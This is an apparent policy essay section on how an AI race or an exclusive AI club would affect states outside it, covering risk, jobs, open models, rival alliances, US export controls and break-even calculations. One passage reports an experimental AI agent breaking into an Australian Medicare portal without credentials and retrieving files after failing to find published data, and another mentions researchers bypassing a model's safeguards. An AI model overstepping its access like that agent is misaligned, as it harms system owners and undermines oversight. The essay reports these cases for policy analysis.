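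## What does a race do to states that are not in it?

Even a club that slowed the race would help excluded states only to the extent that the race was harming them. In the earlier example, their prospects under a race scored 20, but a single score doesn't show that a race can both harm and help a state. An accident at an American company might shut down a Nairobi hospital's computers in the same year that competition between American and Chinese companies made its doctors' software much cheaper.

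A race does not cause everything that happens during it. Powerful AI would cause some harms however carefully it was built, and some gains require only that suppliers compete, which they can do without being reckless.

### The risk without the prize

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If a hurried developer lost control of its AI, these people would suffer along with everyone else, even though their governments had no say in how much risk to take.

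Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a round of safety tests raises a company's chance of finishing first from 30% to 50%, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 5%. The company might think this worthwhile. Peru, which is not in the race, would face the same added risk and at most get useful AI a little sooner. Outsiders therefore have more reason than the racers to want caution, and an advocate of the club can fairly say that outsiders should value anything that actually lowers the risk.

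*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026), published in TIME magazine, says that the rest of the world has little influence over how companies build, test and govern AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) warns that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules too. They have some influence, since the European Union can fine a company that breaks its rules on models sold in Europe. But rules on sales do little to constrain a model that a company is still testing in its home country.

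A war between the leading states would also harm countries that took no part. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, partly because so many industries depend on Taiwanese chips. A nuclear war could be far worse. Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, and scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. These estimates also don't measure how much an AI race would raise the chance of war.

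### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, Australia was exposed, on a small scale, to another country's AI development. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

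After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November. The dates are in Australian time.

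| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
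| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Australia therefore heard nothing for 83 days. Its own bureaucracy, which had rated the incident "low" in impact, then took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But according to IT-Online, the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI also reported activity on three other Australian government sites, although on one of them the agents appear to have downloaded only public material.

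On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon began by apologizing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information early. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended.

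The direct harm was slight, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor". The case is better evidence of exposure than of harm, because an American company's internal test reached into an Australian government system and Australia depended on that company to learn of it.

It does not prove that racing was the cause. OpenAI managers reportedly insisted that tests keep to the release schedule, so haste may plausibly have contributed. But a developer with no competitors could also have given an agent too much freedom on the internet, and Kwon's explanation for the delay had nothing to do with rivals. A club that only limited entry would not have helped either, because the agent belonged to a company in one of the states most likely to be a member.

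Australia was also unusually well placed to respond. It had specialists who could confirm the weakness, an intelligence agency to call on, and a market that OpenAI wanted to keep. In November, its government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A country with a small, overworked IT staff might not have read the email for weeks, and OpenAI might not have sent a senior executive there to apologize.

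### Attacks on weak defences

A person who deliberately used AI to cause harm could do far more damage than a test that went wrong. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) said that assumptions about risk could go out of date in months instead of years.

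AI also helps defenders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that in a single release it fixed 271 flaws identified by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The centre also describes tests in which an AI attacker often got stuck and needed further human guidance where a network was divided into separate parts. It concludes that existing defences still slow AI-enabled attacks if organizations set them up properly.

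The difficulty for weaker states is installing security fixes quickly enough to benefit from them. When Mozilla publishes a repaired browser, anyone can install it, but attackers can also compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong. A bank that updates its computers the same day becomes safer, but a health ministry that takes six months may be in more danger than before, because the flaw is now easier to find. The governments with the fewest engineers probably also have the most old software.

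Faster AI development gives slow defenders less time between one generation of attacks and the next. But much of the danger comes from AI's growing abilities and would eventually arrive even without a race. Only the time defenders lose, and any safeguards developers skip to move faster, should count as harm from racing.

### Jobs that disappear too quickly

In 2024, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but 26% in low-income countries, where more people work on farms or in other manual jobs. On that estimate, low-income countries have less to fear from early disruption to jobs than advanced economies do, although they may also have less to gain.

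Some countries are more exposed than averages suggest because they have built an industry on work that AI does well. In the Philippines, around 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. If AI replaced most of them over fifteen years, many would retire, and younger people would train for something else. If it replaced them in three years, the country would lose export earnings and tax revenue just as it needed money to support the unemployed. It could not easily tax the American or Chinese companies that had taken over the work.

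The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) argues that cheap labour and young populations are already becoming less of an advantage, and that investment will flow to countries whose public services and infrastructure work well with automated supply chains. This is a forecast in an opinion article, and nobody has measured such a shift across poor countries. If the forecast is right, the governments slowest to adapt would lose the most from a sudden change.

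### Cheaper models and free ones

Competition also brings gains, and falling prices are the easiest to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Work that cost $900 one year would cost $100 the next at the slowest of those rates and $1 at the fastest. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

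These figures show that old abilities are getting cheaper, but the newest models can still be expensive. Rivalry is only part of the cause, because better chips and more efficient software would lower costs even for a monopolist. But a monopolist could keep most of the saving as profit, while a company with close competitors has to pass much of it on to customers.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit what the leading companies can charge. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives a lag of five to twelve months. Estimates differ partly because they use different tests, and the gap may be wider in everyday work than in tests that developers can prepare for. Even a model a year behind the best would give a school or tax office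 abilities that no one could buy a few years earlier.

A government that has downloaded a model can adapt it to local languages and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, Chinese open models are becoming the usual foundation for national AI projects in poorer countries. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. Criminals can also download and adapt open models, so a hospital may use the same model as a gang that attacks it.

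Not all of this comes from a race. The Cipher Brief reports that Alibaba published Qwen to bring customers to its cloud computing business, and that DeepSeek published its models to attract researchers. Neither motive requires shortening safety tests. Some companies may publish too hastily, and some gains do arrive sooner because developers hurry. If an AI that can recognize pneumonia reached a clinic without a doctor two years sooner, it could save lives. But most of the price cuts and open models could probably survive if developers agreed on stricter tests and kept competing for customers.

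### Rival invitations

The two leading states are also competing to supply other countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. They included Brazil, Russia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none of the 29 was a member of the G7 or the European Union. The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру.

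The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organization that will promote cooperation and help govern AI for everyone's benefit. Its planned work includes sharing technology and running joint research and education projects. Around the same time, China made more specific offers of its own. Imran Khalid, a columnist sympathetic to Beijing, lists 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres for regional groups such as the African Union, and help for 30 more countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system (Mail & Guardian, 2026).

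These offers are useful but small. If only the 38 signatories shared the training places, each would get about 26 a year. None of the three offers supplies advanced chips, which China itself lacks. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, which suggests that membership does not already provide it.

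The American offer includes more hardware. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating what became the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. The US government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

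American help comes with conditions. *Войната за AI могъщество*, a Bulgarian summary of an analysis in Foreign Affairs, says that Washington expects its partners to respect American export restrictions and to limit their reliance on Chinese technology. China offers cheaper systems and open models, which may appeal to states that can't afford the American ones or aren't allowed to buy them.

Some states are receiving invitations from both sides. The European Union has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, and China has since invited it to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relays a report from Brussels. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China has also invited the United States.

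### What a second supplier is worth

A state that can turn to another supplier should get better terms. Suppose an American AI system is worth 100 to a country, a Chinese one is worth 80, and each costs 30 to supply. If only the American system is available, its supplier can charge up to 100. If both are available, the Chinese supplier can lower its price to 30 and still cover its costs, which would leave the country 50 better off. The American supplier has to match that, so it can charge no more than 50. The country gains 50 from the Chinese offer even if it buys the American system.

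Instead of charging more money, a supplier's government might ask a buyer state for political concessions, such as a vote at the United Nations or a promise to avoid its rival's equipment. The buyer can refuse more easily if there is a second supplier.

The advantage shrinks once a country has chosen a supplier, because changing to another would mean retraining staff and moving data. If switching costs *s*, the American supplier can charge up to 50 + *s*, to a maximum of 100. A switching cost of 40 therefore raises the limit from 50 to 90. Countries have the most bargaining power before they sign, and suppliers may make generous introductory offers to get them to give it up.

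The threat to leave also has to be believable. Anirudh Suri argues in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* that India, France and Japan could make such a threat believable by pooling computing power and talent, much as European countries built Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. He admits that each government would be tempted to abandon the group for its own deal, as happened with tariffs. Tran describes how South Korea, Singapore and India keep their options open by delaying commitments, siding with each power on different issues, or helping to connect rival systems of rules. But Tran thinks staying unaligned is harder now than in the Cold War, because trade and technology tie every country to both powers.

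### Lessons from Cold War aid

Developing countries had two rival suppliers of aid and weapons during the Cold War, and some used the rivalry to their advantage. In 1956, the United States and Britain withdrew their offers to help Egypt pay for the Aswan High Dam. Egypt then nationalized the Suez Canal to raise money, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. The Soviet Union agreed to finance the dam in 1958.

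Research supports the idea that rivalry increased aid. In *Foreign aid: An instrument for fighting communism?*, Boschini and Olofsgård (2007) studied 17 donor countries and linked cuts in aid during the 1990s to falling military spending in the former Eastern bloc, which suggests that donors gave less as the threat shrank. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% when it held one of the council's temporary seats. Their study includes years after the Cold War and measures the value of a vote rather than the presence of a rival donor, but it shows that donors give more when a poor state has something they want.

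More aid did not always help the people it was meant for. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, found that aid to sub-Saharan Africa had a small positive effect on democracy after the Cold War but not during it. He argues that Western donors could not credibly threaten to cut off a government that might turn to Moscow. Bearce and Tirone (2010) found a similar pattern for economic growth, which Western aid promoted only after 1990. These results fit the bargaining mechanism. Governments did get easier terms, but for some rulers that meant money without pressure to reform. A president who can choose between two AI suppliers might likewise choose the one that asks fewer questions about surveillance.

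A superpower could also change the government it was bargaining with. Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Imperialism?*, studied countries where the CIA had helped to install a leader or keep one in power. These countries then imported more from the United States, particularly goods in which American producers were less competitive, but did not sell more to it. Superpower interest therefore led to worse terms for client regimes.

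Suppliers can also switch sides. Somalia was a Soviet ally when it invaded Ethiopia in 1977, but the Soviet Union decided that Ethiopia was worth more. It sent Ethiopia weapons and advisers, Cuba sent troops, and Somalia lost the war. In Angola, outside powers armed opposing sides in a civil war that began in 1975, outlasted the Cold War and killed at least half a million people. Losses like these have to be weighed against any gain from rival offers of aid.

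The comparison with AI is imperfect. American and Chinese companies mostly want customers, and they can sell to both sides of a border without arming either. Most states also trade heavily with both powers, so they have more to lose from a break. But AI is becoming part of weapons and intelligence work, and a government that depends on one power's systems may find it hard to stay out of that power's conflicts.

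### Who gets to bargain

Among states outside the race, middle powers in the chip supply chain have the most leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Neither leading state can easily replace these suppliers. But valuable suppliers also attract pressure. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and the company has lost business as a result. Taiwan, whose factories matter most to the supply chain, is also the most likely to become a battlefield.

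Large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia can offer hundreds of millions of potential users, and they have enough engineers to make open models a real alternative. Bhashini, an Indian government translation service, handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, according to The National. Few countries can turn down a poor offer as easily as India can. But its size does not protect it from sudden job losses, because it has a very large outsourcing industry.

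Small poor countries have the least to bargain with, because a supplier loses little if Malawi or Laos takes its business elsewhere. The Global South, excluding China and India, has under 3% of the world's high-performance computing, according to The National, so many governments must rely on a large foreign provider or do without. Some have minerals, a useful location or a vote that a leading state wants. Kuziemko and Werker found that the extra aid countries received while on the Security Council disappeared soon after they left, which suggests that this kind of leverage can be fragile. Lower prices and free models probably help such countries more than rival offers do, because they require no bargaining, but the countries still need electricity, computers and people who can keep the systems running.

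## What does exclusion cost these states, and is it worse than a race?

The US government has twice announced measures that shut much of the world out of some part of frontier AI, and it withdrew both. They show what exclusion can involve, but neither lasted long enough to show how years of it would affect a country.

### A limit on chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule changed the controls on advanced chips and added a new control on the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models. The bureau, which runs American export controls, called the changes necessary for national security and foreign policy. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world,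 as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes, but the exceptions sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Middle tier | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 per country through 2027, with some ways to get more |
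| Countries under US arms embargoes | About two dozen, including China and Russia | Almost none |

The middle tier's limits had little to do with those countries' own conduct. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the rule's aim as keeping Chinese companies and researchers from getting restricted chips anywhere in the world. On that account, Washington planned to limit Poland's access to chips mainly because of what China might do with them.

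Elon Musk's company xAI put about 100,000 advanced chips into one data centre in Memphis in 2024, twice the basic allowance for a whole middle-tier country through 2027. A country with 50,000 chips could have run AI models for many users but would have struggled to train one that matched the best.

The limits were never enforced. Exporters had 120 days to comply, but on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* records the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". The episode is evidence of what a leading state was prepared to impose, but not of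 the harm the limits would have done.

### A model withdrawn overnight

In the second episode, the restriction did take effect. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

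Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the order in a letter to the company, saying he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But the order applied equally to a hospital in Denmark. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, knew of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

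Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order deprived America's allies of Fable without keeping this ability from America's adversaries.

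On 26 June, the US government let selected American organizations use Mythos again, while foreign partners waited. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Foreign users regained access through this bargain, in which their own governments had no part.

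Even American legislators found it hard to learn why the government had acted. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Someone who sends Fable a question never receives the model itself, so calling the exchange an export is a stretch, according to Harvard Law Review.

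The cut-off probably did little direct harm, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could switch to slightly weaker models. A cut-off of several years, with no good substitute, would be much more serious.

### Four costs of exclusion

The affected states lost different things in the two episodes. There are four kinds of loss to consider separately, because a club could impose some of them without the others.

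| Cost to an excluded state | Diffusion Rule, middle tier | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It may not develop frontier AI | Largely, because of the limit on chips | No |
| It may not use frontier AI | No | Yes, for two models |
| It depends on a supplier that can withdraw | More than before, because building an alternative would be harder | Yes, as the order made plain |
| It has no say over the risks developers take | Yes | Yes |

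The Diffusion Rule shows that a regime can stop a state from developing frontier AI while still letting it use the results. A Brazilian company could not have gathered enough chips to train a rival to OpenAI's best model, but it could have kept using that model over the internet. The rule controlled chips and trained parameters, and the bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The June order did the reverse, cutting French users off from Fable while leaving the French company Mistral free to train whatever it could.

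For most states, the right to develop frontier AI has little immediate value because they could not exercise it. In 2024, the two leaders released 73 cutting-edge models and everyone else released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. But the article proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the costs of catching up, perhaps by pursuing methods the leaders have neglected. A ban on development would rule out such a project before anyone knew whether it could work. It would also weaken these states' bargaining position, since a supplier has less reason to offer good terms to a customer who is forbidden to build an alternative.

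How much a state loses when it cannot use the best models depends on what it needs them for. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that models close to the best are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, in fields such as manufacturing, shipping and healthcare. That seems right for a factory scheduling its deliveries, but it is less convincing for cybersecurity, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw that the defender's model missed. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht says that middle powers' safety from AI threats depends on access to the best foreign defences.

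Dependence harms a state even if the supplier never withdraws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". A bank that takes this seriously has to keep a second system ready, and a government that does may hesitate to annoy Washington over trade. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed after the cut-off about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

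Finally, even a state with access to every model it wants may have no influence over how carefully the club's members build the next one. The Cairo Review warns that as American development becomes more secretive, even allied governments will find it harder to tell how close the leading companies are to AGI. Outsiders have some leverage. A Bloomberg columnist argues in Mint that middle powers could open their markets, schools and hospitals only to companies that meet safety standards. That works best while suppliers compete for those markets, so a club would weaken it if its members agreed on common terms for outsiders. A club could also give excluded states some influence over safety, for example through seats on its inspection body, without letting any of them train a frontier model.

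A race would impose some of these harms as well. The June order came during the present rivalry, before anyone had built a complete club, and a government in an all-out race would have even more reason to keep its best models at home. Outsiders would also have little say over the risks the racers took. Each harm therefore counts against the club only to the extent that it exceeds what a race would cause. The loss of the right to develop AI is the most certain of these additional harms, since a race leaves every state free to try. The loss of access is harder to judge, because a race could lead states to offer customers generous access or to keep their models secret.

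### Four worlds for middle powers

How much exclusion harms these states also depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, focus on two variables (Winter-Levy 2026). These are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

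In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More computing power brings dramatic gains, and companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their research. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so the gap between American and Chinese systems grows quickly. Washington then has the motive and the ability to restrict access to the best systems. Winter-Levy and his colleagues see the beginnings of such a regime in the events of June 2026. American allies might lobby for a tiered system that gave at least their government agencies access, but the public would get very little.

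The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage, and their names suggest where they belong in the table below. Each percentage is the income a country loses if it has only open models. The percentages are invented to show how the two variables combine. They assume that a year of slow frontier progress adds 1% to the income of a country that can use the results, and that a year of fast progress adds 5%. They also assume that open models are three months behind the best models in a small-gap world and two years behind in a large-gap world.

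| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Adopt for Advantage: 0.25% | Transform or Die: 1.25% |
| Large gap | Tiered Access: 2% | Chokepoint World: 10% |

Exclusion therefore does the most harm in Chokepoint World, where an excluded country misses more with each month of delay. When the gap is small, exclusion from the frontier matters much less, and a country's income depends mainly on how well it uses what anyone can download. Fast progress might still be very disruptive, but access to the frontier would do little to reduce the disruption.

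The club would itself cause part of the frontier premium, however. Open models keep the gap small, and a lasting entry limit would restrict them. An effective club would therefore push the world from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. The club would do outsiders little harm if its limit were easy to get around, because they would not really be excluded.

Some people doubt that the premium is or will be large. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, mocks predictions that Europe will be finished within five years unless it begs for frontier models. She thinks plans to trade European subsidies and building permits for access would only deepen Europe's capture by American companies. At the other extreme, an article by the research organization Forethought describes a possible future in which superintelligence lets the United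 States produce 99% of the world's output. Nobody can rule out either view with much confidence, so a state deciding whether to accept exclusion cannot know how much it would be giving up.

States with a strong position in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, could avoid some of the harm from exclusion. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think this position is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that pose the greatest threat to middle powers.

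### The break-even point

Exclusion and a race can now go into one comparison. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe under a race and *r* the chance under the club. Let *L* be what a state would lose in a catastrophe, and *E* what exclusion costs it compared with the race, including any gains from rivalry that it gives up. Exclusion is better for the state only if

(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *E*.

If a catastrophe would cost a country the equivalent of 30 years' national income, and the club lowers the chance of it from 10% to 8%, the added safety is worth 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 years' income. Lowering the chance to 2% would be worth 2.4 years' income. All the figures in this comparison are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

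Now suppose exclusion lowers the country's growth by one percentage point for ten years. Its income is about 1% lower than it would have been after the first year, about 2% lower after the second, and so on. Over the decade, the shortfalls add up to about half a year's income. By this estimate, the club is worth it in both cases, but only barely if the risk falls to 8%.

But the losses continue after the decade ends. Even if growth then returns to its old rate, the country's income stays about 9% below the level it would have reached, so each further year adds about 9% of a year's income to the total loss. That total exceeds the value of the smaller reduction in risk, 0.6 years of income, in about the eleventh year, and that of the larger reduction, 2.4 years of income, in about the thirtieth. If the country instead catches up steadily over the ten years after exclusion ends, the total loss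 is about one year's income, which is more than the smaller reduction is worth but less than the larger one is.

An excluded state should therefore care a great deal about how long the regime lasts and whether it can catch up afterwards. A regime that excluded it for ten years and then helped it recover could be worth accepting, even if a permanent one with the same effect on risk would not be.

National income is a crude measure of these losses. It leaves out a state's ability to defend itself, and it counts a dollar lost by a rich household the same as a dollar lost by a poor one. A government might also reasonably give up more income than the break-even amount to avoid a disaster, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The formula is still useful because it shows which facts would have to be different for the answer to change.

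### What would change the answer

The most serious objection to the club is that it may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. If its members go on racing each other behind an entry limit, the reduction in risk, *p* − *r*, may be close to zero, and then any loss from exclusion is too large. If the club made its members race harder, outsiders would face a higher risk as well as the losses from exclusion. In the example where exclusion lowers growth by one percentage point for ten years, with no catching up afterwards, the club has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points just to offset the losses within the decade.

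The cost could also be far larger than one point of growth. If full access to frontier AI would raise a country's growth from 3% to 13% a year, and exclusion denied it the whole increase for ten years, its income would end up about 60% below what it could have been. The shortfalls over the decade would add up to about 3.8 years' income. Removing the entire 10% risk would be worth only 3 years' income, so the country would lose more than it gained even if the club eliminated that risk. This is roughly the situation in Chokepoint World. However, the losses count against the club only if the country would have shared in that growth under a race, and racing states might also have kept the best systems to themselves. Very fast progress could also make a race more dangerous, which would raise *p* along with *E*.

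Guaranteed access would greatly reduce the loss from exclusion, if the guarantee held. Suppose a state without access loses 3 years' income, and a state with reliable access loses only 0.5, because it still can't develop its own systems and has less bargaining power. If *w* is the chance that the supplier breaks its promise, the expected loss is 0.5 + 2.5*w* years' income. When the safety gained from the club is worth 0.6 years' income, the state should accept exclusion only if *w* is below 4%, which requires an almost certain promise. When the gain is worth 2.4, the state can accept a *w* of up to 76%, so even a promise that the supplier will probably break may be good enough.

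After the June 2026 cut-off, it is hard to put the chance of an American withdrawal below 4%. Winter-Levy and his colleagues note that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks earlier. A withdrawal is also most likely when a model seems dangerous or decisive, which is when foreign users would miss it most. A treaty with penalties or a stock of chips on the excluded state's own soil would help. A copy of the model's trained parameters would be the strongest guarantee, because nobody could switch it off from abroad, but providing one would hand over much of what the club exists to keep from spreading.

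Some states have little to lose from denial. A country might lose only a tenth of a year's income if the free models already meet its needs, or if most of its schools and clinics have no reliable electricity. It would be better off overall if the club lowered the chance of catastrophe by just a third of a percentage point, from 10% to about 9.7%. Some of the poorest states may be in this position during the first decade, but small early losses can compound. Poor countries lost little in 1800 by not having steam engines, but they lost a great deal over the following century. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, has warned of a "Second Great Divergence", in which some countries fall far behind as they did during the Industrial Revolution, Hindustan Times reports.

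Extinction would change the calculation most, because no sum of national income measures it well. If we put the loss at 1,000 years' income, which is arbitrary and arguably much too low, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a full year's income. A club that achieved this would seem worthwhile for almost any state, even if exclusion were expensive. But a club that raised the risk by the same amount, for instance by provoking an attack or letting its members develop AI in deeper secrecy, would do equally great harm. Nobody can estimate a regime's effect on the risk to within a tenth of a point. The case for the club therefore depends almost entirely on whether it makes catastrophe less likely at all, and hardly on the economic cost of exclusion.

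On the same figures, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is also worth a year's income to the United States and China, and either could probably reduce it by more than that by slowing its own developers.
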